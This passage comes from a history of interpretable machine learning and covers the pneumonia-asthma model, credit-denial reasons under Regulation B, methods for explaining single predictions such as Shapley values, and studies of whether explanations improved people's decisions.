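Models with similar error rates also made different mistakes. The researchers compared five models, each set to select about 40 per cent of the test patients to go home. Fifty-three patients who died had been selected by at least one model, but only seven of them had been selected by all five. Whether a patient was advised to go home could therefore depend on which of these models was used.

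Rich Caruana, a member of the team, later gave a different account of the accuracies, recalling that the best method was a neural network trained to make several related predictions at once (Caruana 2017). *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The 1997 comparison used a different measure and an ordinary neural network rather than the one Caruana describes.

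The team nevertheless decided against using the network on patients, because another program had learned from the same data the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern arose mainly because asthmatics received aggressive treatment, and Caruana adds that they tend to seek help sooner. Hospital record-keeping may also have contributed, because the database did not distinguish between a condition that nobody had mentioned and one the patient did not have. An asthmatic too ill to give a medical history could therefore have counted as a non-asthmatic.

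The rule predicted well for patients who would receive the usual hospital care, but the model was supposed to help decide who needed that care. Cox had this kind of prediction in mind, since acting on the model would change the conditions that made it accurate. Testing the model on more hospital patients would not have revealed the problem, because the asthmatics among them would have received the same treatment and the rule would have helped the model score well. Breiman's claim that more accurate models give more reliable information therefore needs qualifying, because that information is about the conditions under which the data were collected.

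A logistic regression can learn the same pattern, but the pattern appears as a negative weight for asthma, which a physician can notice and change. The researchers could not inspect the neural network this way, and they reasonably worried that it contained other such patterns. About two decades later, Caruana and his colleagues fitted an additive model to the data and found that chest pain and heart disease also seemed to reduce the risk, again because such patients get prompt care. In the abstract for his AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana explains that the rule-learning program that had alerted the team to the asthma problem in the 1990s had not produced rules about these conditions. He believes the neural network had learned these patterns too.

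The additive model lost little or no accuracy. On the pneumonia data, a version that included pairs of inputs had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a random forest and 0.84 for logistic regression. Logistic regression's AUC was much higher in this comparison than the 0.77 reported for the 1990s. The analyses differed in other ways, but the increase fits Efron's warning that the size of a new method's advantage depends on how much effort goes into the older method.

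In *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, Caruana presents the ability to remove such patterns as a major benefit of additive models. The curve for asthma is easy to remove but harder to replace correctly. A flat curve would mean that asthma makes no difference, whereas doctors believed that it increased the danger. The data contain no asthmatics whom doctors had sent home, so the right curve has to come from medical knowledge outside the data. If the model is retrained without asthma, a related input such as chronic lung disease may take over some of its effect.

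### The dispute in the 2020s

Researchers have since used Breiman's Rashomon effect to dispute his Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the existence of many equally good models helps to show that accuracy and simplicity need not conflict. If a problem has many models with nearly the same accuracy, there is a good chance that at least one is simple. Finding it can require an enormous search, and Rudin notes that Breiman did not have modern computers. A hospital, for example, could search the models of pneumonia risk for one that is short, accurate and free of the asthma pattern.

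This argument is a good reason to look for a simple model before settling for a black box, but it does not guarantee that every problem has one. It is most convincing for data such as medical or credit records, where each input has a meaning and chance limits how well any model can predict. The forest's small advantage on the diabetes data is consistent with this. The argument is much less convincing for photographs or ordinary text, where the inputs are the brightness of individual pixels or fragments of words, and no short set of rules has come close to the accuracy of large neural networks.

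A simple model found this way may also be only one of several that fit equally well, so being simple does not make it a true account of the process. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), by a statistician trained as a data modeller, argues that Breiman's two cultures should work together to choose among such models. It returns to considerations Cox had raised, including links with background knowledge and insight into causes. Test-set accuracy cannot show which model does better on these, because the models are equally accurate.

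## How was a single prediction explained?

A lender with a simple and accurate model still has to decide what to tell an applicant it turns down. Regulators could check Hoadley's credit scorecards weight by weight, but an applicant wants to know why her own score was too low. By the late 1970s, American law required lenders to tell her. At about the same time, MYCIN's developers were programming it to answer WHY and HOW questions.

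### Reasons for refusing credit

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, age and several other grounds, and required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of these amendments. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they knew they would have to explain their decisions. It also wanted applicants to "learn where and how their credit status is deficient", for example that they had lived in the area for only a short time.

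The detailed rules are in Regulation B. The Federal Reserve Board was in charge of it until July 2011, when Congress transferred the job to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)*, 2011). The bureau's most recent amendments, which took effect on 21 July 2026, left the duty to give reasons in place. According to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, they concern disparate impact (policies that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group), the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes.

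CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. The reasons it gives must be the principal ones, and it may not say only that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. This excludes reconstructed explanations like those of Wick and Thompson's REX, which could include reasons the expert system had never used. A lender must disclose a principal reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. Disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

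However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". This is less than Congress intended in 1976. Most people could guess that a longer residence is better, but an applicant who reads "age of automobile" may not know whether her car was too old or too new.

### Measuring from the maximum or from the average

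Even with a scorecard that just adds up points, the main reason for a rejection is not obvious. Suppose a lender scores applicants on how much of their available credit they use, how long they have been in their job, and whether they have paid past debts on time. The pass mark is 100, and an applicant scores 85.

| | Credit use | Time in job | Payment history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 60 | 40 | 55 | 155 |
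| The applicant | 25 | 10 | 50 | 85 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 30 | 30 | 45 | 105 |
| Applicant's distance below the maximum | 35 | 30 | 5 | 70 |
| Applicant's distance below the average | 5 | 20 | −5 | 20 |

Her largest shortfall from the maximum is in credit use, where she lost 35 points. Her largest shortfall from the average is in time in job, where she is 20 points behind, while her payment history is above average. The results differ because people who just pass typically get only half of the available points for credit use, so her 25 points are close to normal.

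The distance from the maximum shows where she could gain the most points, while the distance from the average shows how she differs from people who narrowly got a loan. Both are reasonable to want to know, but if the lender gives only one reason in the notice, the factor it names will depend on which calculation it used. If it gives two, it will name credit use and time in job either way.

The CFPB describes two acceptable methods. One compares the applicant with the average of people at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other compares the applicant with the average of all applicants. A lender may use any other method that gives substantially similar results. Measuring from the maximum is not one of the two described methods, and in this example it gives a different main reason from the comparison with people who just passed.

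The two methods that the CFPB describes can also disagree. Suppose all applicants average 42 points for credit use, 24 for time in job and 48 for payment history. The applicant is then 17 points behind on credit use and 14 behind on time in job, so credit use is the main reason again.

None of these comparisons shows her the easiest way to get the loan. She needs 15 more points, which she could get from credit use or time in job, but not from payment history, where she can gain only five more. The points do not reflect how long each change would take. She may be able to pay off a credit card within months, but building a longer record in the same job takes years.

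### Weights of evidence and nomograms

Medical statisticians developed a similar way of explaining individual predictions. In *Statistical and Knowledge-Based Approaches to Clinical Decision-Support Systems* (1984), David Spiegelhalter and Robin Knill-Jones wanted a statistical program to show the reasons for its conclusions as openly as an expert system did. In their work on diagnosing dyspepsia (indigestion), they presented each patient's findings as a balance sheet of evidence for and against a disease.

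Each finding has a weight of evidence:

weight = 100 × ln(share of people with the outcome who have the finding / share of people without the outcome who have it)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and multiplying by 100 avoids decimals. A finding that is equally common in both groups has a weight of zero. The program starts with a score for the outcome's overall frequency, 100 × ln(number with the outcome / number without it), and adds the weights. It then converts the total into a probability.

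For the 168 cardiac-arrest patients, the starting score is 100 × ln(24/144) = −179. Of the 24 people whom the paramedics revived, 22 had a fast initial rhythm, compared with 13 of the other 144. The weight of a fast rhythm is therefore 100 × ln(0.917/0.090) = 232. Here is the balance sheet for a patient who had a fast rhythm and improved after defibrillation:

| Evidence | Weight | Running total | Chance of revival |
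|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −179 | −179 | 14% |
| Fast initial rhythm | +232 | +53 | 63% |
| Improved after defibrillation | +86 | +139 | 80% |

The final figure matches the data, in which the paramedics revived 20 of the 25 people in this group. A physician can see how much each finding contributed and in which direction. The weights also have a clear meaning, unlike MYCIN's certainty factors.

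Adding the weights is correct only if the findings do not repeat each other. The weight of 86 is accurate because it was calculated only from patients with a fast rhythm. If a clerk had entered the rhythm twice under different names, and the program had added 232 both times, the chance of revival after the first two findings would have been 94 per cent instead of 63. Findings often overlap in less obvious ways, so Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones used logistic regression to adjust the weights, which usually made them smaller.

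A nomogram is a printed chart for adding up such contributions. Each input has a line marked with its possible values. The reader finds the patient's value on each line, looks up the corresponding points on a scale, adds them, and finds the total on another line marked with probabilities. The length of an input's line shows how much that input can change the prediction, and the patient's position on the line shows the input's contribution in this case. *Research directions in interpretable machine learning models*, a 2013 conference tutorial by Van Belle and Lisboa, describes nomograms as the most traditional kind of interpretable model.

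A nomogram has a baseline too, because it usually gives zero points to the value that lowers the prediction most. A cardiac-arrest patient without a fast rhythm would therefore get no points for rhythm. On a balance sheet, the same fact has a weight of −239 and looks like the strongest evidence against revival. Both give the same probability, but a reader who looks only for large numbers would miss the rhythm on the nomogram.

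Van Belle and Lisboa point out two other limitations. To represent a curved relationship, the builder of a nomogram has to divide a measurement into ranges and assign points to each one. A small difference in judgment between two laboratories can then put the same tissue sample in neighbouring grades and abruptly change the patient's prognosis. A nomogram also doesn't show when a patient is unlike anyone in the data used to build it.

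By the mid-2000s, machine-learning researchers had drawn nomograms for naive Bayes, a classifier that adds up evidence as if the inputs were independent within each outcome, and for some support vector machines, which separate classes with a boundary. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) show a naive Bayes explanation for an adult woman in third class on the *Titanic*. The model starts from the overall survival rate of 32 per cent and gives her a 67 per cent chance of surviving. Her sex raises the prediction a lot, her third-class ticket lowers it, and being an adult lowers it slightly.

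### Removing one input at a time

A neural network or a random forest has no list of points to read off, which was also a problem for lenders who adopted machine learning. Consumer Compliance Outlook notes that the complex relationships in such models can make it hard to give the specific reasons for refusing an applicant.

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed a method for any classifier in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008). They compared the model's prediction for a case with its prediction when one input is unknown. Since most models need a value for every input, the program tries each possible value in turn and averages the results:

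contribution of input i = f(x) − average of f(x with input i replaced)

To explain a model's prediction for a single case, the program changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they are. The analyst can express the difference between the original and new predictions in probabilities or as a weight of evidence.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko thought a method that worked with any classifier would be more convenient as well as more widely applicable. If a hospital or company replaced its model with a better one of a different type, users could keep the kind of explanation they were used to. They could also compare how two models treated the same case.

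For a scorecard, removing one input at a time gives the same answer as one of the methods the CFPB describes. If the replacement values come from all applicants, the contributions for the applicant with 85 points are −17 for credit use, −14 for time in job and +2 for payment history. Each contribution is her points for that input minus the average for all applicants. They add up to −29, the difference between her total and the average total of 114.

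The method can fail badly when one input makes another unnecessary. Suppose a lender automatically refuses anyone who has been bankrupt or has defaulted on a loan, and an applicant has done both. If the program replaces her bankruptcy with "yes" and then "no", the model's output is still a refusal each time because of the default, so the bankruptcy appears to contribute nothing. The same happens to the default because of the bankruptcy, so the program finds no reason for the refusal.

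Štrumbelj and Kononenko criticised the method of hiding one input at a time, using the logical function OR with two true inputs as an example. The result of "1 OR 1" is 1, and hiding either input does not change it, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither matters. It would also be illegal for a lender to act on that conclusion, because the CFPB requires lenders to disclose any factor that led to an automatic refusal.

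The zeros are useful in showing that the lender would still refuse the applicant if she had only the bankruptcy or only the default. But she asked why the lender refused her, and the bankruptcy and the default are both good answers.

### Averaging over sets of inputs

Erik Štrumbelj worked with Kononenko at the University of Ljubljana on a method that hides every possible combination of inputs instead of one at a time. For each set S of inputs, they calculated

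Δ(S) = average prediction when only the values in S are known − average prediction when no values are known

If each input to the earlier OR function is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average prediction with neither input known is ¾, because three of the four combinations give 1. Once one particular input is known to be 1, the result must be 1, so the difference is 1 − ¾ = ¼. The difference is also ¼ when both inputs are known to be 1.

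Štrumbelj and Kononenko divided this quarter by averaging over the orders in which the values could become known, as statisticians had done with gains in R². Whichever input comes first adds ¼, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a contribution of 1/8.

These contributions are Shapley values, with the input values as the players and the change in the prediction as the earnings they share. They therefore always add up to the difference between the model's prediction for the case and its average prediction.

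The next table compares the two methods for the applicant with a bankruptcy and a default, under two possible lending rules. The calculations again treat "yes" and "no" as equally likely for each input. The contributions are in percentage points.

| The lender refuses people with | Average refusal rate | Change to explain | Each input's contribution, removing one at a time | Each input's contribution, averaging over sets |
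|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either problem | 75% | 25 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Both problems | 25% | 75 | 50 | 37.5 |

When either problem is enough for a refusal, removing one input at a time explains none of the change. When the lender refuses only people with both problems, it explains too much of the change (100 points instead of 75). Averaging over sets of inputs gives the right total in each case. However, the averaged contributions are positive under both rules, so the applicant cannot tell from them whether she could get the loan by resolving just one problem, which would work only under the second rule. The researchers planned to identify the most important interactions between inputs in later work.

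Their earlier version of the method, from 2009, had retrained the classifier for every set of inputs. The 2010 version only needs to run the existing model, but an exact calculation still takes far too long with many inputs. They therefore estimated each contribution by sampling:

1. Put the inputs in a random order and make up a random case.
2. For every input that comes before the one of interest, replace the made-up value with the real one.
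3. Run the model on the result twice, once with the made-up value of the input of interest and once with its real value.
4. Record the difference between the two predictions, repeat many times and take the average.

The number of repetitions depends on how much the differences vary. It is

z²σ² / e²

where σ² is the variance of the differences, e is the acceptable error, and z is 2.58 for 99 per cent confidence. For probabilities, the variance can't exceed 1, so about 65,000 repetitions per input are always enough to get within 0.01. Real models usually need far fewer. On the hepatitis data that Breiman had used, the variance averaged over the inputs was at most about 0.05, which corresponds to some 3,300 repetitions per input.

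Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained predictions from eight kinds of classifier on 23 data sets, using an ordinary laptop. Most explanations took less than a minute. The main exception was a data set on irregular heartbeats with 279 inputs, where a single explanation could take more than an hour. Štrumbelj and Kononenko doubted that anyone could make sense of an explanation with a hundred or more inputs anyway.

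They showed with examples that the contributions reflect what a model has learned. A decision tree and a random forest both classified an animal as a bird, but the tree used only its feathers, while the forest also used its two legs and its lack of teeth and hair. In another example, a support vector machine had found patterns in random data, and the explanation displayed them. Such an explanation describes the model correctly but would mislead anyone who took it as a description of the world. The researchers measured speed and sampling accuracy, but their evidence that the explanations were useful came from examples like these and favourable comments from cancer specialists.

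The choice of baseline affects this method just as it affects credit notices. Štrumbelj and Kononenko treated all values of an input as equally likely, so as not to assume that some mattered more than others. In the lending example, this means assuming that half of all applicants have been bankrupt and half have defaulted. If each problem instead affects a tenth of applicants, independently of the other, the lender, which refuses anyone with either problem, turns down only 19 per cent of them. The bankruptcy and the default then share a change of 81 percentage points, so each gets 40.5 instead of 12.5, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

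Made-up cases can also be impossible, as they could be with TREPAN, and the model's predictions for them still affect the contributions.

### Local gradients

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010), a group mostly in Berlin, used small changes in the inputs to explain single predictions. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, they observed that a typical classifier predicts well but doesn't show why it gave a particular label to a particular case. They wrote that decision trees were the only existing method that could, overlooking nomograms and naive Bayes, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko had discussed in the same journal five months earlier.

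The Berlin method uses the gradient, which is the list of slopes that show how fast the predicted probability changes as each input increases slightly from its present value. A large positive slope means that a small increase would make the outcome more likely. For logistic regression, the slope for an input with weight b is

slope = b × p × (1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability. If the weight is 1, the slope is 0.25 for a person with a predicted chance of 50 per cent and about 0.02 for one with 98 per cent. In this model, the slopes of any two inputs have the same ratio for everyone. In a neural network the ratio can differ from person to person, so an input can have the largest slope for one patient and a negligible one for another.

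Gradients don't require a baseline, since they compare a case only with slightly different versions of itself. But like raw regression coefficients, they depend on the units of measurement.

Slopes can also fail to show the reason for a prediction. Suppose the predicted risk of death from pneumonia is steady until age 60 and then climbs. For a patient aged 40, the slope for age is zero, because being 41 would make no difference. Yet her age may be the main reason her predicted risk is lower than the average patient's. Removing age, or averaging over sets of inputs, would reveal this because both methods compare her with older people.

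The OR function causes trouble here too. A smooth version of it is

f = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

which gives the usual results when both inputs are 0 or 1. The slope for x₁ is 1 − x₂, and the slope for x₂ is 1 − x₁. When both inputs are 1, both slopes are zero, so the gradient gives neither input any credit.

Some models have no useful slopes. A scorecard's points change in steps, and a decision tree's prediction stays the same until an input crosses a threshold, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. For classifiers that return only a label, Baehrens and colleagues fitted a smooth approximation to the classifier's answers and used the approximation's slopes. The explanation is only as faithful as the approximation, which may be poor near a sharp boundary, where small changes matter most.

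The best-known local methods appeared a few years later. LIME (2016) generates cases close to the one of interest, runs the model on them and fits a simple model to the results. *Interpretable machine learning* classifies it as a local surrogate. Like TREPAN, it tries to imitate the original model, but only for cases near the one being explained. SHAP (2017) uses Shapley values. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with introducing these values as a way to explain single predictions, and *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of SHAP, presents itself as an extension of their work. It also argues for explaining one prediction at a time because the relationships between inputs and predictions can be easier to describe for a single case than for a complex model as a whole.

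## Did explanations help the people who received them?

By 2010 researchers could explain a single prediction from almost any model, but they had seldom checked whether the explanations helped the people who read them. Favourable comments, like those Štrumbelj and Kononenko collected, show that people like an explanation, not that it helps them understand the model or make better decisions.

Studies of explanation have measured four outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people find the explanations clear or helpful, whether they accept the model's advice, whether they understand the model well enough to work out what it would predict in another case, and whether they make better decisions. One of these can rise while another falls. For example, a doctor using the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk might learn from an explanation that the model treated asthma as protective.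 She would then understand the model better, and her decisions would improve because she would stop accepting its advice about asthmatics.

### What physicians asked for

In August 1980, Stanford University held a tutorial on medical computing for physicians. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, sent a questionnaire to the people who had registered and to a random sample of Stanford faculty and local physicians who had not. They received answers from 85 registrants, about 90 per cent of the physicians who had signed up, and from 61 of the 149 others. Among other things, the physicians rated 15 statements about what a computer consultation system should be able to do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). These are some of the average ratings:

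| The system should | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions about diagnosis and treatment | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
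| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

Explanation came top of the list. The two statements about accuracy demanded perfection, which physicians don't expect of human consultants either, so the ranking doesn't show that they cared more about explanations than about accuracy. They also never had to choose between a system that explained more and one that made fewer mistakes. Forty-six per cent of the physicians had no experience with computers, so many of them were guessing what they would want from such a program.

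Fifteen researchers who were building such systems taught the tutorial, and half of the participants filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. These participants' average rating for all the demands rose from 0.44 to 0.72, but the ranking of the demands stayed the same. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians were serious about these demands, and that systems without such capabilities were unlikely to be clinically effective, however accurate their advice. The survey supports the first claim. Although some later writers described it as an experiment, it could not test the second, because it recorded what physicians wanted and did not measure whether the capabilities helped them.

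Teach and Shortliffe advised developers to build systems that justify their advice in "understandable and persuasive" terms. A system can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other.

### Explanations that changed people's minds

Fourteen years after the survey, Ye and Johnson (1995) wrote in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* that there was still little evidence that explanations affected people's confidence in an expert system's advice. They showed 20 practising auditors the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system, along with traces, justifications and explanations of strategy, much the same three kinds of explanation that Clancey had distinguished.

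The explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the advice, and justifications changed their attitudes most. This supports Clancey's and Swartout's view that a trace leaves out something practitioners want. But it only indirectly supports building systems that justify themselves, because the explanations changed the auditors' belief in the conclusions, which can increase without their decisions improving. Suppose an auditor working alone reaches the right conclusion in 85 cases out of 100, and the expert system does so in 70. If good justifications persuade her to follow the system every time, she will make 15 more mistakes in every 100 cases.

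Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply to other fields where, as in auditing, decisions depend on judgment, have serious consequences, and are hard to verify. People in those fields are also the least likely to find out that a persuasive explanation has misled them.

*Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl, 2000) found a similar effect with film recommendations. The researchers studied MovieLens, a website that uses the ratings of people with similar tastes to predict how much a person will like a film. They showed 78 users 21 explanations for a recommendation and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to see the film. A simple bar chart of the ratings given by similar people did best. Some explanations did worse than no explanation, including a more complex graph that added information about the similar people.

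A bar chart that explains a recommendation can persuade more people to see a film, but they might not enjoy it. Herlocker and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to test whether explanations helped people choose films better. The results were inconclusive, but 86 per cent of the users they surveyed wanted MovieLens to add the explanations.

### Which learned rules would experts follow?

The auditors and film-goers judged one piece of advice at a time. When a program learns a set of rules, an expert can judge the rules before anyone applies them. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) tried this in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* with rules for detecting early dementia, which a program named FOCL had learned from patients' age, sex, education and answers on two standard memory tests.

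The rules were short, but some made little sense to a neurologist. One classified a patient as normal if the patient was over 86 and had needed to hear an address more than twice before repeating it correctly, though both facts should count as signs of impairment. FOCL builds a rule by adding one condition at a time, so by the later conditions it has few patients left to compare, and chance patterns can look informative. Often several conditions are about equally good, and the program does not favor the one a doctor would expect.

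The researchers solved this by deciding in advance what each input could count as evidence for. More mistakes and greater age could count only as evidence of impairment, and more education only as evidence against it. FOCL then ignored any condition that broke these restrictions. Over 50 random divisions of the data, its average accuracy was 90.7 per cent with the restrictions and 90.6 per cent without them. When the researchers reversed all the restrictions, so that greater age, for example, could count only as a sign of being normal, accuracy was still 88.1 per cent. Accuracy alone was therefore a weak guide to whether the rules made medical sense.

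Two neurologists then read 32 sets of rules, half of them learned with the restrictions, and rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each set when screening patients.

| | Average rating without restrictions | Average rating with restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist working on the project | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Outside neurologist | 0.25 | 2.38 |

The outside neurologist's ratings are the better evidence because that neurologist did not know the purpose of the research. They rose by about as much as the other neurologist's, but only to 2.38, which is not very favorable. Both differences were statistically significant across the sets of rules, but two people are too few to represent neurologists in general.

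The study also tested the common practice of using size to measure comprehensibility. The neurologists' ratings had correlations of 0.43 and 0.62 with the number of wrong-way conditions, ignoring the sign, but only 0.21 and 0.02 with the total number of conditions. All the sets were fairly short, though, so size might matter more for a model with hundreds of conditions.

In *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), Pazzani, Mani and Shankle repeated the comparison for dementia screening and for assessing the risk of intellectual disability. The experts were again more willing, on average, to use rules learned with the restrictions, which were at least as accurate as the others.

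Experts in both studies preferred rules that agreed with what they already believed. This is often sensible, since restricting a program to such rules would have stopped it from concluding that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia. But the restriction would also block a true discovery that contradicted medical opinion. Pazzani and colleagues recognised that surprising conditions might lead to new insights, and they planned a version of FOCL that would allow a surprising condition when no alternative was informative enough. They did not test whether the neurologists would diagnose patients more accurately with the rules they preferred.

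### Could people understand what they read?

A person can be willing to follow a rule without understanding it, so understanding has to be tested separately. Muggleton and colleagues tested it by measuring how well students classified new cases after reading learned rules. The same model can often be presented in several forms, as the tree for the cardiac-arrest patients was, and *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (Huysmans et al., 2011) compared different forms.

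Inexperienced users answered questions about models in each form. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables, the form they also found easiest to use. This advantage may not extend to larger models, because tables can grow very quickly. A table that lists every combination of ten yes-or-no inputs has 1,024 entries, whereas a tree can leave out questions that make no difference.

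Other researchers studied explanations of probabilities, mostly in Bayesian networks, also called belief networks. These are diagrams that link each variable to the others it directly depends on. When a user enters a finding, such as a symptom, the program recalculates the probability of everything else in the diagram. Some builders of rule-based systems, including Clancey, had argued that probabilistic reasoning was difficult to explain. Elsaesser (1987), in *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference*, built an automatic explainer for such calculations that took into account people's usual errors about probability. In his experiments, people without training found the explanations acceptable, and their understanding improved.

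Nearly forty years later, Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Verbal, Visual and Combined Explanations*, still start from the problem that people have trouble understanding Bayesian networks, even though researchers consider these models transparent. They find that the usual software does not make the reasoning clear, and they have designed verbal and visual additions to guide users through common patterns of inference. Ai and colleagues, who translated learned programs into plain English, found that putting a model into words is not always enough either.

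### Did anyone make better decisions?

Suermondt and Cooper (1993), in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, reported one of the few early experiments on how explanations affected people's decisions. The experiment used ALARM, a Bayesian network with 37 variables that uses readings from a patient's monitors to estimate the probability of emergencies during surgery. Another program, INSITE, explained ALARM's conclusions by showing which findings supported them, which conflicted with them, and how each finding affected them.

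Six junior doctors training in anaesthesia and seven medical students each diagnosed ten written cases. For each case, they gave their own opinion, consulted ALARM, and then gave their opinion again. Each participant could also ask INSITE for explanations in half of the cases, which produced 65 readings with explanations and 65 without.

| After consulting the program, the reader | Without explanations | With explanations |
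|---|---|---|
| Added at least one new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| Had a smaller share of wrong diagnoses | 13 | 16 |
| Chose more confident actions | 19 | 31 |
| Chose less confident actions | 10 | 4 |
| Rated ALARM's model as too simple | 14 | 24 |
| Rated the advice better than "somewhat helpful" | 35 | 31 |

Explanations mainly helped readers avoid new mistakes. They did much less to help readers drop wrong diagnoses they had already made. The researchers thought ALARM's probabilities could seem odd on their own, and that readers took more notice of them once they saw the reasons. But readers with INSITE also had more to look at, and spending longer on a case may itself have helped.

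The evidence for this benefit is also weaker than the researchers' p-value of 0.03 suggests. That figure, for the difference between seven readings and one, matches a one-sided test, which counts only differences in favour of explanations. A two-sided test gives about 0.06. Both tests assume the 130 readings were independent, but they came from only 13 people, and one careless reader could have produced several of the seven.

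Readers did not rate the advice as more helpful when it came with explanations. They were more critical of ALARM, probably because INSITE showed them how much the network left out. Suermondt and Cooper called this difference significant, but its p-value was 0.10. If the effect is real, a study that measured only how helpful people found the program would have missed the improvement in their diagnoses.

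The study's most serious limitation was that, to avoid misleading anyone, the researchers used only cases in which ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first. Readers who agreed with ALARM more often were therefore bound to be right more often, so the results could not distinguish explanations that helped readers think from explanations that merely persuaded them. The increase in confidence was welcome because ALARM was right, but it would have been dangerous if ALARM had been wrong. Suermondt and Cooper acknowledged this, and the first question they left for later research was whether explanations of misleading advice would give people false confidence or help them reject the advice.

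Few of the other studies had even tried to measure decisions:

| Study | Liking | Acceptance | Understanding | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsaesser | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Suermondt and Cooper | Yes | No | No | Yes, with correct advice only |
| Ye and Johnson | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pazzani and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Herlocker and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but inconclusive |
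| Huysmans and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Acceptance is much easier to measure than the quality of decisions. A researcher can ask an auditor how strongly she believes a conclusion, but to judge her decision, the researcher needs a case with a known right answer. The physicians in the 1981 survey had also made acceptance look like the main obstacle, so developers naturally concentrated on it.

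Other experiments with expert systems in the 1980s and 1990s found that well-designed explanations could improve people's performance and learning as well as their opinion of a system. People tended not to use explanations that took too much effort to obtain, and they did better with explanations that appeared automatically and concerned the case in front of them. Their expertise also affected which kinds they chose to read. Suermondt and Cooper had similarly wondered whether clinicians would think INSITE's explanations were worth the considerable extra computing time.

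A much larger experiment has since tested what happens when the advice is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when the model also marked the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced it. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Explanations gave the clinicians an opportunity to notice that this model was relying on the wrong things, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two losses was small enough to be due to chance.

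## What did the 2012 meetings mean by interpreting a model?

A clinician who consults a model has to decide whether to act on its prediction, but neuroscientists who train models on brain scans often have no use for the predictions. If a researcher trains a model to tell from a scan whether a volunteer is looking at a face or a house, she already knows the answer, because she chose the picture. She wants to learn which parts of the brain carry information about the picture.

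In April 2012, the European Symposium on Artificial Neural Networks (ESANN) in Bruges included a session on interpretable models in general. Interpreting models was also a central concern of a workshop that December at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a major machine-learning conference. The organisers of both meetings thought that interpreting a model had a lot to do with choosing its input variables, but for different reasons.

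### Brain decoding at NIPS

Functional MRI gives a reading for each of many thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. The traditional analysis tests one voxel at a time for a difference between two conditions, such as seeing faces and seeing houses, and produces a map of the voxels that differ. In brain decoding, a program takes many readings at once and learns to predict the picture the person saw or, in medical research, the diagnosis. Researchers then test the program on scans it was not trained on. If it does better than chance, the readings contain information about the picture.

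The description of the *2nd NIPS Workshop on Machine Learning and Interpretation in Neuroimaging* (2012) gives the organisers' case for decoding. Testing voxels one at a time helps locate an effect in a particular region, but it is less suited to predictions about an individual and ignores relationships between distant regions. If a disease affects a whole network of regions, for example, they may shrink together, and a decoder can use the combined pattern.

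The organisers considered feature selection particularly important in this field because the main aim was scientific insight, not just a "black-box" predictor. In some other fields, a machine-learning researcher can ask an expert which inputs to use, as Shapiro did when he broke up the chess endgame. Neuroscientists could not fully answer that question because they were trying to find out the answer themselves.

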